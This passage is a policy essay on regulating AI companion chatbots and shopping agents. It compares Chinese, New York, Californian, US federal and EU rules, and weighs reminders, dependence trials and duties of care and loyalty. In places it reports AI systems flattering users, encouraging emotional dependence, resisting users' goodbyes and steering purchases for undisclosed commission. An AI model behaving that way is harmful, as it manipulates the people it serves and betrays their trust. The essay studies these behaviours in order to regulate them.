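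An assessment before launch suits a personalised agent better than most rules in the Children's Code do, because it doesn't depend on naming a feature in advance. The provider would have to ask how its agent affects people who use it every night, including those with nobody else to talk to, and an authority could read the answer without opening Ruth's conversations. The law could avoid the vagueness that troubled the Ninth Circuit by specifying what to measure, such as how users' hours compare with what they planned, how much time they spend with other people, and how often the agent endorses conduct that most people would condemn. An American legislature would also have to avoid making companies judge lawful speech, which the last of those measures might do.

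Rules that exclude users are poorly suited to adults. Banning lonely people from using companion agents would require every user to prove that she wasn't lonely, and it might send lonely people to something worse. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), which had support or input from companies including Apple, Snapchat and TikTok, warns that intrusive protections could push vulnerable users towards unregulated services. These companies have an interest in that conclusion, but the British gambling figures give some reason to take it seriously.

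The main weakness of assessments is their timing. Trials so far suggest that attachment to an agent grows with use while enjoyment fades, but before launch nobody has used the agent for a year. An assessment that ended at launch would cover only early use, when an agent like Ruth's does people the most good. The law would have to make the provider repeat the assessment with real users after six months and again after a year, and let the regulator order changes if the later results were worse.

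## What have the first laws on AI companions borrowed?

The first laws on AI companions took effect in New York in November 2025, in California in January 2026 and in China in July 2026. Their drafters took most of the clauses from gambling, consumer and child-protection law. China's law requires companies to assess AI companions before launch, and the European Commission has proposed the same for chatbots that minors can use. The new laws are too new for anyone to know how they affect users, so evidence on how the older rules worked is often the best guide.

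### Which services are companions?

China's Interim Measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The measures exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't provide such interaction. New York's 2025 law covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human relationship. Such a system remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about the user's feelings and keeps up a personal dialogue, according to the Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. California's SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations.

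Ruth's agent is a hard case for all three definitions because it orders groceries as well as keeping her company. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concluded that policymakers gain nothing by separating companions from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship, since the risks come from the same technology and design. Britain seems to be moving the same way. According to Tech Policy Press, it plans to keep under-18s off chatbots built for sexual role-play and to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on chatbots in general.

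Companies have a lot to gain from a narrow definition. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their main products.

### The Chinese measures, clause by clause

Most of China's clauses have a recognisable ancestor.

| What China requires | Older rule it resembles |
|---|---|
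| A reminder after every two hours of continuous use | Reminders that show gamblers how long they have played |
| A pop-up for users who show signs of excessive dependence | The British duty to look for gamblers coming to harm |
| An immediate stop when the user asks to leave | Bans on obstructing cancellation |
| No virtual partners or relatives for minors | Age limits on gambling and social media |
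| A minors' mode with time limits and parental controls | Children's design codes |
| A safety assessment before launch, and again at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | Impact assessments, and the size thresholds of the Digital Services Act |
| Separate consent before training a model on sensitive conversations | Data protection law |
| A check by app stores that a companion app has done its assessment | Rules that make shops answer for what they stock |

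The first two duties are separate in Article 18 of the Measures. Every user gets the two-hour reminder, and users who seem dependent also get a pop-up telling them that they are reading the output of an AI. Some summaries wrongly merge the two duties, so that only dependent users get the reminder.

The exit rule forbids a provider to keep a user talking after she asks to leave. It is among the easiest rules to check, because an inspector could simulate goodbyes, as De Freitas and his co-authors did.

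Two other clauses go well beyond their predecessors. Article 8 forbids providers from pandering to users excessively, making them emotionally dependent and so damaging their real relationships. Article 10 forbids providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Both articles protect adults. Unlike the EU's AI Act, they apply even when the provider uses no deception or hidden technique. They come closer to Ruth's case than anything in the older laws.

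A Chinese regulator who took up her case would still have to show that her agent agreed with her too much, that she depended on it, and that she spent less time with her sister as a result. The rule on goals looks easier to enforce. If the provider had trained the agent to maximise the hours people spent talking to it, the provider's own records would show this, and Mill's remarks about sellers who profit from temptation would support the regulator. But if the provider had aimed only for high ratings, it could answer that its goal was to satisfy users.

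The Measures also require providers to collect an emergency contact, and to contact that person if a user is clearly in danger of suicide or faces a serious financial loss. British bookmakers have no comparable duty to call a gambler's family. Ruth's contact would probably be her sister. A call could save Ruth's life, but users who know the app may call a relative have a reason to tell it less.

Article 8 also shows the danger of letting a state supervise private conversation. The clause on pandering appears in the same list as a ban on content that violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the official term for unwelcome accounts of the Communist Party's past. A company that builds tools to detect excessive agreement can also use them to detect opinions the state disapproves of.

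The Chinese scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) argue in the social science journal of Sun Yat-sen University that the Measures define their central concepts poorly and identify vulnerable people too crudely. The Measures give special protection to minors and the elderly, so a bereaved man of 50 doesn't get the extra safety warnings that a healthy 70-year-old gets. Dong and Wang want a user's mental state to count as well as age.

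### What Chinese companies did

Three of China's largest technology companies withdrew companion features around the time the rules took effect. According to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026), Tencent removed its companion service from the chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June, and ByteDance and Alibaba ended theirs on Doubao and Qianwen on 15 July, the day the Measures came into force. Singer and Sheehan had warned in February that the draft could burden such companies heavily (*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, 2026), and closing a feature is one way to avoid that burden.

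The companies removed more than the law required. The Measures ban virtual partners and relatives only for minors, but adults lost theirs too. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026), an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, describes how users of these features had been able to build any character they liked and choose its personality, tone and professional field, so a user who had created a patient tutor to teach her history presumably lost that as well.

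Some of the companions survived. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, gave users three months to move their data to Maoxiang, its companion app, before deleting the data from Doubao on 15 October. Companies running other chatbots reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qianwen and started asking for identification. Many of these users apparently went to services that the new rules cover, whereas a gambler who leaves a licensed site may end up on an illegal one. The move may be an improvement, because a dedicated companion app can hardly deny that it offers emotional interaction, although lonely people can still confide in the ordinary Doubao.

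Doubao's change may have hurt users who were already attached. When the American companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many users on internet forums described something like grief. Doubao's notice period gave users time to prepare, but nobody has published figures on how they fared.

Outsiders can learn little else about compliance. Provincial regulators review the safety assessments every year, but the Measures don't require anyone to publish them. A visible withdrawal isn't clear evidence of compliance either, because companies had been removing companions for other reasons, such as sexual content, since at least 2023. The highest fine, for a breach that endangers life or health and does actual harm, is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). ByteDance would take in that much in about five seconds at the sales it reportedly hoped for. Companies probably care much more about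 the regulators' power to stop a service altogether.

An older Chinese rule gives a reason for caution. In 2019 the government, which could order every game company to obey, limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed over seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common afterwards. Their data didn't identify which players were children, so the rule may have helped some of them.

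### California and New York

SB 243 requires providers of AI companions to tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might reasonably think otherwise. Providers must also watch for signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to help, according to CalMatters (2025). They must remind users they know to be minors to take a break every three hours, and protect them from sexually explicit material. The first version of the bill would also have banned rewards at unpredictable intervals, which loot boxes also use, but legislators removed the ban.

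New York's 2025 law imposes similar duties. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, summarises them as a protocol for suicidal users and notices to users that the companion isn't human. New York requires the notices for adults too, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that.

The two states differ in who can enforce the law. In New York only the attorney general can, and the penalties go into a suicide prevention fund. California also lets a person who can show that a breach injured her sue for her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher. The fixed sum means she does not have to put a dollar value on the harm, but she must still show that the breach caused it. If a chatbot failed to remind a boy to take a break and he talked to it all night, the provider could argue that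 he would have carried on anyway, just as William Hill argued that Calvert would have gambled with other bookmakers. If reminders rarely work, that argument will often be correct.

Xin Yanyan (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, writes that in these early laws American legislators treat a relationship with an AI companion as the user's own business and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. She says that China, in its draft, also tries to protect people's social relationships.

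That contrast is out of date for minors. On 28 October 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a second law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lists twelve "unsafe" features. With minors, a chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has emotions, claim a personal relationship, give personal opinions, raise the child's feelings unprompted, engage in "flattery or sycophancy", or encourage the child to keep secrets or withdraw from other people. The law covers any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation, except systems that businesses use internally and tools that can't stray from a specific purpose such as customer service.

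The ban on flattery has no close precedent in the children's codes, and the law doesn't define flattery. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a chatbot that tells a girl she has done well on her fractions may be flattering her or giving accurate praise. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, so even a chatbot that rarely flattered could face a large penalty. If minors had a million conversations with it and a court found flattery in one in a thousand, the theoretical maximum would be $25 million.

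A company might therefore make its chatbot colder than the law intended, or challenge the law in court. The Ninth Circuit blocked parts of California's design code because companies couldn't tell what was "materially detrimental" to a child, and "flattery" seems about as vague. But that court's rulings don't bind judges in New York.

The law also affects adults, because a provider may offer the twelve features only after checking the user's age, and a user's own statement that she is an adult isn't enough. If Ruth lived in New York, she would have to prove her age before her agent could act like a friend, but the law would give her no further protection after that.

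California added a second law in September 2026, according to ABC News. It requires developers to assess the risk that a chatbot poses to children, show how they tried to eliminate it, and submit to an independent audit. This is close to the method of the British Children's Code. The law replaces a stricter proposal, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which would have kept children from using any companion that could foreseeably do things such as encourage self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill because he feared it might amount to a total ban. His concern was reasonable, since a developer can foresee that almost any language model will eventually say almost anything to someone.

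### The bills in Congress

Congress had several bills on chatbots and children before it in 2026, and each borrows from a different tradition.

The GUARD Act would use age verification to keep under-18s off companion chatbots and require regular reminders that a chatbot isn't human. A Senate committee backed it 22–0, though Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reports that senators expected serious difficulty in the full Senate. The CHATBOT Act relies on parents, who could customise a child's chatbot. Ambrose prefers this approach but finds the bill flawed. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would require safety by design and independent audits, and would ban advertising targeted at children.

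A bill that two House Democrats proposed in July goes furthest in addressing dependence. It would require developers to regularly assess whether their products foster dependence and to disable harmful features for minors, according to Whitford (2026).

None of these bills appears to have become law. Any that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

The bills that rely on parents assume that parents know what their children do. Parental controls can't do much for a child whose parents don't know that the child uses AI. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a survey of 970 French children and teenagers and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general AI tools at least weekly, while parents put the figure at 26%. Of the users that age, 14% said they confided in the AI.

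### Article 14 of the KIDS Act

The KIDS Act proposal sets a minimum age for social media accounts but not for chatbots. Its Article 14 instead sets design rules for companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use. Providers must avoid features and behaviour that simulate a relationship in ways likely to create emotional dependence. By default, they may not reuse what a minor said in earlier conversations, unless safety requires it. They must assess the risks before launch and monitor them afterwards.

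The assessments come from the children's codes, and the memory rule draws on data protection law. Roeingh adds that social networks, video platforms and games may not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically or display it prominently to minors, and must make it easy to opt out. These requirements are similar to dark-pattern rules and protective defaults, and an inspector could check them in ten minutes using a new account.

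The test of dependence is much harder to apply because it requires a prediction. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. But a chatbot can become a friend without calling itself one. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, point out that a language model seems human because it learned from human conversation, not because someone gave it a face, as with a robot. Its developers may not have intended the effect and may be unable to control it completely. People also see human qualities in things that have none.

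Teo and colleagues also describe "emergent vulnerabilities", which arise from the interaction itself. A confident 16-year-old might become dependent after six months of nightly conversation, even though no questionnaire on the first day would have identified him as vulnerable. If this is right, a provider can't protect vulnerable users just by identifying them when they sign up.

### What a chatbot should remember

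Memory helps make a companion feel like someone who knows the user. The explanatory text of the KIDS Act also raises the concern that memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns.

But memory also helps a system to notice a crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one teenage user in 1,000 is in serious danger on a given evening, and that a boy writes that he has given his guitar away. If people in danger are ten times as likely as others to write something like that, the chance that he is in danger is about 1%. Now suppose he also talked about suicide the night before, which people in danger are fifty times as likely to have done. If the two signs are independent:

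- Odds of danger = 1/999 × 10 × 50, or about one to two

That is a 33% probability. A system that no longer has a record of the first conversation would have only the 1% to go on and might reply with a remark about guitars.

The KIDS Act allows for this with its safety exception, but New York's second law makes no exception for emergencies. It forbids a chatbot to use a minor's health information or personal matters from any earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago. Where the 2025 law also applies, the provider must still have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts. A lawyer could probably argue that the provider may check old conversations under this protocol as long as the chatbot's replies don't draw on them, but the legislature should have made that explicit.

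A provider could build such a system with a separate program that keeps a short record of serious warning signs and checks each new message, while the chatbot starts every conversation afresh. If the program detected danger, it could prompt the chatbot to ask the boy how he was and offer a helpline. It would not pass on his girlfriend's name or his favourite song. The record would be extremely sensitive, so the law should limit how long the provider keeps it and forbid using it for anything else.

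Remembering more doesn't always make a chatbot safer. The Youth AI Privacy Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, includes a finding that extended conversations weaken a chatbot's safeguards, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. A model with a record of six months of a boy's gloomy conversations might treat gloom as normal for him.

The benefit of making companions forget is also uncertain. In Kirk's trial, memory had little effect on attachment over four weeks. Unless longer trials find a larger effect, Article 14's memory rule gives up something useful for a gain that nobody has measured, and only the safety exception makes it defensible. The rule more clearly benefits privacy, because providers can't exploit information they aren't allowed to reuse.

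### Do reminders change behaviour?

Nearly all these laws include reminders, perhaps because reminders are cheap, politically uncontroversial and easy to inspect. One kind states that the user is talking to a machine, and the other shows how long the user has been talking to it.

The first kind of notice helps someone who has forgotten, or never knew, that the chatbot isn't a person. A man who believes that a real woman is trapped inside his chatbot might benefit from hearing otherwise, although he might also take the notice as part of the plot. The notice offers much less to Ruth, who has always known. In Cheng's experiments, flattery influenced people just as much when they thought an AI had written it. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that such reminders could distress isolated users by telling them that their only confidant isn't a person. Their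 argument doesn't rest on an experiment, but it is a reason to test the notices before requiring them every two or three hours.

A chatbot can also undermine a notice in its next sentence. If a banner reads "this is an AI" and the chatbot then complains that the company makes it say that, the provider has displayed the required words but kept up the illusion that the user is talking to a person. Inspectors should therefore check what the chatbot writes after the notice.

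Gambling offers direct evidence on reminders about time. Auer and Griffiths (2015) studied an online casino that showed players a pop-up after 1,000 consecutive spins. When the message only gave the number of spins and asked whether they wanted to continue, 0.67% stopped at once. When it also said that few people play that much and that the chances of winning don't improve, the share roughly doubled to 1.39%, but almost 99 players in 100 still kept going. The figures don't capture players who may have stopped a little later.

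TikTok had a similar result with teenagers. In 2024 NPR reported on internal documents about a tool that prompted young users after an hour of use a day. In the company's tests, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok objected that the documents, which came from a lawsuit, had been quoted misleadingly in it.

These numbers give a rough idea of what China's reminder might do for Dana, who plans to stop after two hours but usually talks for four. The reminder would appear just when she plans to stop. If she responded as often as the slot players did to the better message, she would stop on time about five nights a year and gain $15, or $3 a night. Omar stops at two hours anyway, so he would rarely see it. The rule passes the test of asymmetric paternalism because neither of them loses much, but Dana would still overstay on about 360 nights a year.

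A pause works better than a message, at least for people who want the pause. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied *one sec*, an app that makes people wait briefly before opening a program they want to use less, then asks whether they still want to open it. The 280 users in the study backed out 36% of the time. In a further experiment, the delay and the chance to back out were effective, but the message asking people to reflect was not. These users had installed the app themselves, so they resemble Dana much more than Ruth.

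A legislator could apply this by requiring a one-minute pause after two hours of conversation, with "finish for tonight" as the easiest button to press. It would also help to let users choose, in the morning, when the pause will come. Ruth would wait the minute and carry on.

The timing rules have a gap as well. China counts continuous use, so a girl who talks to a companion for 25 minutes before school, at every break and again in bed might never see a reminder, although she spends more time with it than Dana does. Counting total daily use would trigger one, but a provider can do that only if it recognises her each time she returns.

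### Testing for dependence that takes months

Article 14 requires providers to avoid designs likely to create dependence, and the House bill would make them assess the risk regularly. Neither duty will have much effect unless providers can measure dependence, which may take a year to develop.

Before launch, a provider can test a chatbot on simulated users. A program could play a lonely teenager through 300 evenings in a few hours, and check whether the chatbot ever discourages him from seeing friends, acts hurt when he leaves or grows more intimate as the months pass. This would find bad behaviour that builds up slowly, which a sample of single answers would miss. But it can't show whether a real teenager would become attached to the chatbot and neglect his friends, because the simulated one has no real friends.

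After launch, a survey of people who have used a chatbot for a year can badly misstate how much dependence it causes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new users were already prone to dependence. If 80 of those 100 still use the chatbot a year later, along with 180 of the other 900, the dependent share has risen from 10% to 31% without the chatbot making anyone dependent. The survey can also understate the harm if the people the chatbot harms most quit before it takes place. A two-year Finnish study of nearly 2,000 chatbot users, which 杨 mentions, linked long-term use to more anxiety and depression, but such a link can't show how much of the difference the chatbots caused and how much depends on who kept using them.

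A randomised trial can test the effects of a suspect feature. The provider would give some new users a version with the feature and others a version without it, then follow everyone, including those who left. It would ask how much time they spent with other people, whether they had tried to cut down and failed, and how they felt when they couldn't use the chatbot. Kirk's trial also suggests an early warning sign that a provider could see within weeks. If users come back more often while rating their conversations lower, how much they want to use the chatbot has begun to diverge from how much they like it.

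Such a trial needs a lot of people, because the effects so far are small. A standard rule of thumb, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is:

- People needed in each group = 16 / (effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an effect of 0.10, about the size of the fall in loneliness when Zhao's participants gave up AI, takes 1,600 people in each group. If two thirds drop out within the year, as in the survey of Character.AI users, the provider has to start with 4,800 in each. A company with 100,000 monthly users could run such a trial, but an app with 5,000 would have to rely on trials of similar features elsewhere.

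The KIDS Act exempts micro and small enterprises from monitoring after launch, but not from the assessment before it. EU law generally counts a company as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. A dozen engineers can run a companion app with a million users on someone else's language model, so a threshold based on the number of users, like China's, would fit the risk better.

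Testing chatbots on children raises an ethical problem, because nobody should assign a 13-year-old to one to find out whether he becomes dependent. A provider could instead start everyone on the plainer version and gradually release the warmer features to randomly chosen families who had agreed to take part. An independent board would stop the trial if the first groups did worse. Adults can volunteer for longer and riskier comparisons, and their results would at least indicate which features to worry about.

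Someone also has to make providers publish what they find. The European Policy Centre's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* notes that many of the harms from companions happen in private conversations and affect users unevenly, so outsiders will seldom discover them. A feature that seriously harms 5% of users and doesn't affect the rest may barely change the average score, so the regulator should ask for separate results for the heaviest users and for the loneliest.

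Providers also replace their models every few months, so a company may withdraw an agent before a year-long trial of it ends. A regulator could have providers test features that carry over from one model to the next, such as memory or messages that invite the user back. The provider could also keep a small random group of users on the plainer settings permanently, as a comparison for each new model. The law professor Gaia Bernstein has proposed a public-health framework called *From Bans to Recalls*, which Brookings (2026) discussed at an event in May. Recalling a companion after a year is harder on users than recalling a dangerous toaster, because people will have come to depend on the companion. Evidence of harm after three months is therefore far more useful than certainty after twelve.

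## Should an AI agent owe its user a duty of care or loyalty?

Legislators who ban specific features have to guess what companies will build next. They can instead set a standard of conduct, which requires a company to treat its customers in a certain way and leaves a regulator or court to judge whether it did. No statute lists every way to drive badly, for example, so courts ask whether the driver took reasonable care.

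A duty of care would require the provider of Ruth's agent to take reasonable steps to avoid harming her. A duty of loyalty would require it to put her interests before its own. A company can breach either duty without breaching the other. OpenAI's 2025 update that made its model flatter users looks like carelessness, because the company began withdrawing it within days. A provider that tested its agent thoroughly and then had it steer Ruth towards shops that paid commission would be careful but disloyal.

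### Advisers who may not say yes

An investment adviser in Britain or the EU must find out what a client knows about investing, what she wants the money for and how much she can afford to lose. The adviser may recommend only investments that suit her. For example, the adviser must not recommend that a pensioner who lives on her savings put them all into one mining company, even if she wants to.

A broker who only carries out orders has a lighter duty. For complex products such as options, the broker must ask whether the client has enough knowledge and experience to understand the risks, and warn her if she doesn't, but she may go ahead anyway. If she asks on her own initiative to buy ordinary shares, the broker needn't check at all. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also lets advisers carry out orders from "insistent clients", who reject their adviser's recommendation, as long as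 the adviser first explains that the order goes against the advice, and why.

These rules distinguish doing what a client asks from telling her it is a good idea. Ruth's agent resembles a broker when she tells it to buy a particular coat, but when she asks which coat to buy, it resembles an adviser and should consider that she is saving for a boiler. It could also help her write a cold letter to her sister without assuring her that her sister deserves it. In Cheng's experiments, endorsement caused harm, and a rule against unfounded endorsement would not restrict what Ruth can do.

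Suitability is harder to judge in a quarrel between sisters than in a portfolio, because a quarrel has no equivalent of a risk profile. But under the financial rules, an adviser who can't obtain the necessary information may not make a recommendation, and the same principle can apply here. Ruth's agent has heard only her side, so it should tell her that and decline to say who was right.

Human advisers don't always live up to these standards. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained actors on nearly 300 visits to financial advisers around Boston. The advisers tended to go along with clients who chased recent gains, a mistake that was good for business, and to push those with cheap, diversified funds towards expensive ones. Stricter duties may help. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi compared American states with different rules for brokers who sell annuities, and found that a duty to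 put the client first raised risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point. But they could measure returns, and there is no comparable measure for Ruth's friendships.

The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, covers more than advice. Banks, insurers and other firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm and helping them pursue their own financial objectives. Firms must also monitor how customers fare. A similar duty would require Ruth's provider to study people who use its agent every night, even if none of them complains.

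The Consumer Duty doesn't require a firm to protect a customer from a risk inherent in the product if the firm reasonably believes that she understood and accepted it. Ruth's provider could rely on this exception for the time and money she spends. It would have more trouble relying on it if its own research showed that people like her became isolated and it hadn't told them.

### Loyalty to users and to shareholders

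The American law professor Jack Balkin proposed in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies should owe their users duties like those of doctors and lawyers. These professionals are fiduciaries, meaning the law requires them to act in the interests of people who depend on them. A patient has to reveal intimate facts and can't easily check the doctor's work, and a user is in much the same position with an AI agent.

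Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They would forbid companies from processing data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. In *Two AI Truths and a Lie* (2024), Hartzog argues that transparency and consent are too weak for AI because companies will collect all the data they can, people will get used to it, and the companies will say it benefits everyone. He instead proposes combining duties with design rules, protective defaults and "data dead ends".

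Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a company like Facebook makes money by holding users' attention and selling it. A strong duty to users would conflict with that business model, while one weak enough to avoid the conflict would change little and might make the company look more trustworthy than it was. They preferred to consider changing the business model and the market.

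Balkin replied that directors must already obey laws that cost shareholders money, such as pollution limits, and that a statutory duty to users would be another such law. This answers the formal objection but not the practical one. A breach would be harder to prove than illegal pollution, which a factory's neighbours can measure, because a manager who makes an agent slightly more clingy can describe the change as better service.

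Loyalty is also ambiguous when people want something that may be bad for them. In 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which it had criticised for flattery a few months earlier, then restored it within days after users who were attached to it protested. The European Policy Centre, in a paper on AI companions, cites this as evidence that attachment can bind customers to a product. A company loyal to its users' wishes would have restored the model, while one loyal to their long-term interests might have refused, or given them a few months to say goodbye. A statute that required only "loyalty" would leave a judge to choose between these.

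### The law of agency

The law has long imposed duties on agents, meaning people who act on someone else's behalf, such as solicitors and buying agents. Such an agent must follow the client's lawful instructions, take reasonable care, tell her what she would want to know about the business at hand, and make no secret profit from it.

Courts enforce the ban on secret profits strictly. In 2004 Cedar Capital Partners negotiated the purchase of the Monte Carlo Grand Hotel for a group of investors, who paid €211.5 million. The seller paid Cedar a €10 million commission, which Cedar hadn't properly disclosed to the buyers. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court held that the commission belonged to the buyers, who did not have to prove that they had overpaid. Under the same rule, if Ruth's provider secretly took 5% on every coat, she could claim the money without showing that the coats were bad or that the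 agent had made her lonely.

A computer program isn't a legal person, so it can't owe its user a duty. A court would have to decide whether the provider had undertaken to act for the user. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged customers' loans, and took commission from the lenders, owed those customers no duty of loyalty, because the dealers were plainly selling cars for their own profit. One customer still won under consumer credit law, because the commission was 55% of the total charge for his loan. A company that advertises an assistant as "working for you" would find it harder to compare itself to a car dealer than a shop with its own sales chatbot would.

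Agency law works less well for Ruth's evening conversations with the agent. The duty to obey would support an agent that took her side because she had told it to. The duty to inform might be more useful, because an honest human agent would tell her if criticising her sister was what kept her talking.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would require

The legal scholar Christoph Busch warned in August 2025 that the EU's plans paid little attention to AI agents that buy things, according to MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025). The Commission's proposal now has two articles about these agents, and The Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by two lawyers at William Fry, explains how the articles would work.

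Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can, without human intervention, make decisions and take actions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts. This covers a program that reorders washing powder as well as a conversational agent. Dolejš adds in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that software remains covered even if its user approves every purchase, and that the definition may extend to simple tools that follow fixed rules.

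Under Article 26, a company that offers such a system must make each consumer choose on first use whether to:

- confirm every contract
- confirm only some contracts, according to criteria such as a maximum price
- confirm none

The company must record the user's choice in a lasting form and let her change it at any time. When the agent asks for confirmation, it must first show her the price, the seller's identity and other basic information. She keeps her consumer rights even if she lets the agent buy everything without asking her. Article 26 does not cover financial services, and Article 27 relaxes the information duties when both buyer and seller use automated systems.

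Ruth could let her agent buy groceries freely but require her approval for clothes. She might also cap each purchase at £25, but thirty purchases at £20 would still cost her £600, so a monthly spending limit would protect her better. These provisions do not oblige the agent to consider whether she needs the thirty items.

Under Article 26(4)(b), a provider that receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the merchant, must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever level of autonomy she chose for the agent. The two lawyers describe this as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification. A provider that earns its money from subscriptions could let its agent buy without asking, while one that relies on commissions would have to ask its customers to confirm. According to Dolejš, Busch worried that agents might otherwise become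 "double agents".

This clause gives providers a good reason to refuse commissions, but the disclosure itself may do little. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had volunteers guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 on average if their conflict was secret, and about $24 if they had to disclose it. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not by enough. If Ruth's agent earned commission on 120 purchases a year, she would see 120 warnings and probably soon stop reading them. Britain took a simpler approach to investment advice and banned most commissions from the end of 2012.

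An agent can also give biased advice even if nobody pays its provider. It may rely on a glowing review of a coat without recognising that the manufacturer paid for the review. *Adapting UK consumer protection for AI* (Dzhingarov, 2026) therefore argues that when an article has been paid for, the disclosure should be machine-readable.

Merchants have their own reasons to keep independent agents off their sites. Amazon obtained an injunction against the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, but the Ninth Circuit overturned it in August 2026. The court held that, on the evidence so far, the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems for the purposes of the federal computer fraud statute. If Amazon had won, its customers might have had to rely on Amazon's own assistant, which has a conflict of interest.

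### Advertising inside a conversation

OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would show advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT. It promised to label them clearly and keep them separate from answers. The European Policy Centre points out that Facebook also made promises about users' control that weakened as its commercial incentives grew. Meta, Facebook's owner, earned 99% of its $164.5 billion revenue in 2024 from advertising.

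Even scrupulous labelling leaves a conflict of interest over how long the user spends with the agent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider shows one advertisement every ten minutes and earns 2p from each. It earns 6p from a half-hour conversation and 36p from a three-hour one. A provider that charges a flat subscription earns the same from both, and pays more for computing in the long one. The subscription provider still gains if Ruth is too attached to cancel, but not from each extra hour she spends.

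Article 26(4)(b) wouldn't cover this conflict, because an agent that keeps Ruth talking until the next advertisement isn't proposing a contract. The conflict also extends to what she reveals, because advertisers value personal information, and the European Policy Centre cites research in which empathetic answers made people more willing to share it. A former OpenAI researcher who resigned over the issue wrote that advertising based on what people confide "creates potential for manipulation" that nobody has the tools to understand.

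The same paper proposes restricting advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes, and imposing a duty of care in emotionally sensitive settings. It proposes supporting these measures with independent ratings modelled on Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and publishes the results. Ratings would make a general duty more concrete, since a company with a poor score would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. But the tests would have to cover users' long relationships with these products. The paper warns that a clinical study of a chatbot's harms could bring the chatbot under medical-device rules, which discourages such research.

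The restriction on advertising is hard to apply to products because general assistants can become companions without anyone deciding that they should. A legislator could apply it to conversations instead, so that a user who started to talk about her grief would see no more advertisements that evening. The provider would lose a little revenue whenever its software misclassified a conversation, which seems tolerable.

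### When to comply, warn, delay or refuse

These models suggest different responses to different requests.

| What Ruth asks for | What the agent should do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Her usual groceries | Comply | She gave a lawful, harmless instruction |
| A coat that exceeds her budget | Warn her, then comply | She set the budget and may change it |
| An angry message to her sister, at midnight | Offer to wait until morning | Waiting costs little, and she can't unsend it |
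| A verdict on the quarrel | Discuss it, but explain that it has heard one side | An adviser without the facts shouldn't recommend |
| Her savings sent to a man she met online last week | Delay, and refuse if it looks like fraud | The loss would be large and probably permanent |
| Help with harming herself | Refuse, and help her reach someone | The harm could be fatal |

Warnings should be rare enough that Ruth still reads them. If she had asked in advance for a binding budget, the agent should hold the coat purchase for a few days instead of just warning her.

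Delay is useful because it doesn't require the agent to know better than Ruth. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the customer into making it. Ruth's message to her sister involves no fraud, so the agent should send it at once if she insists.

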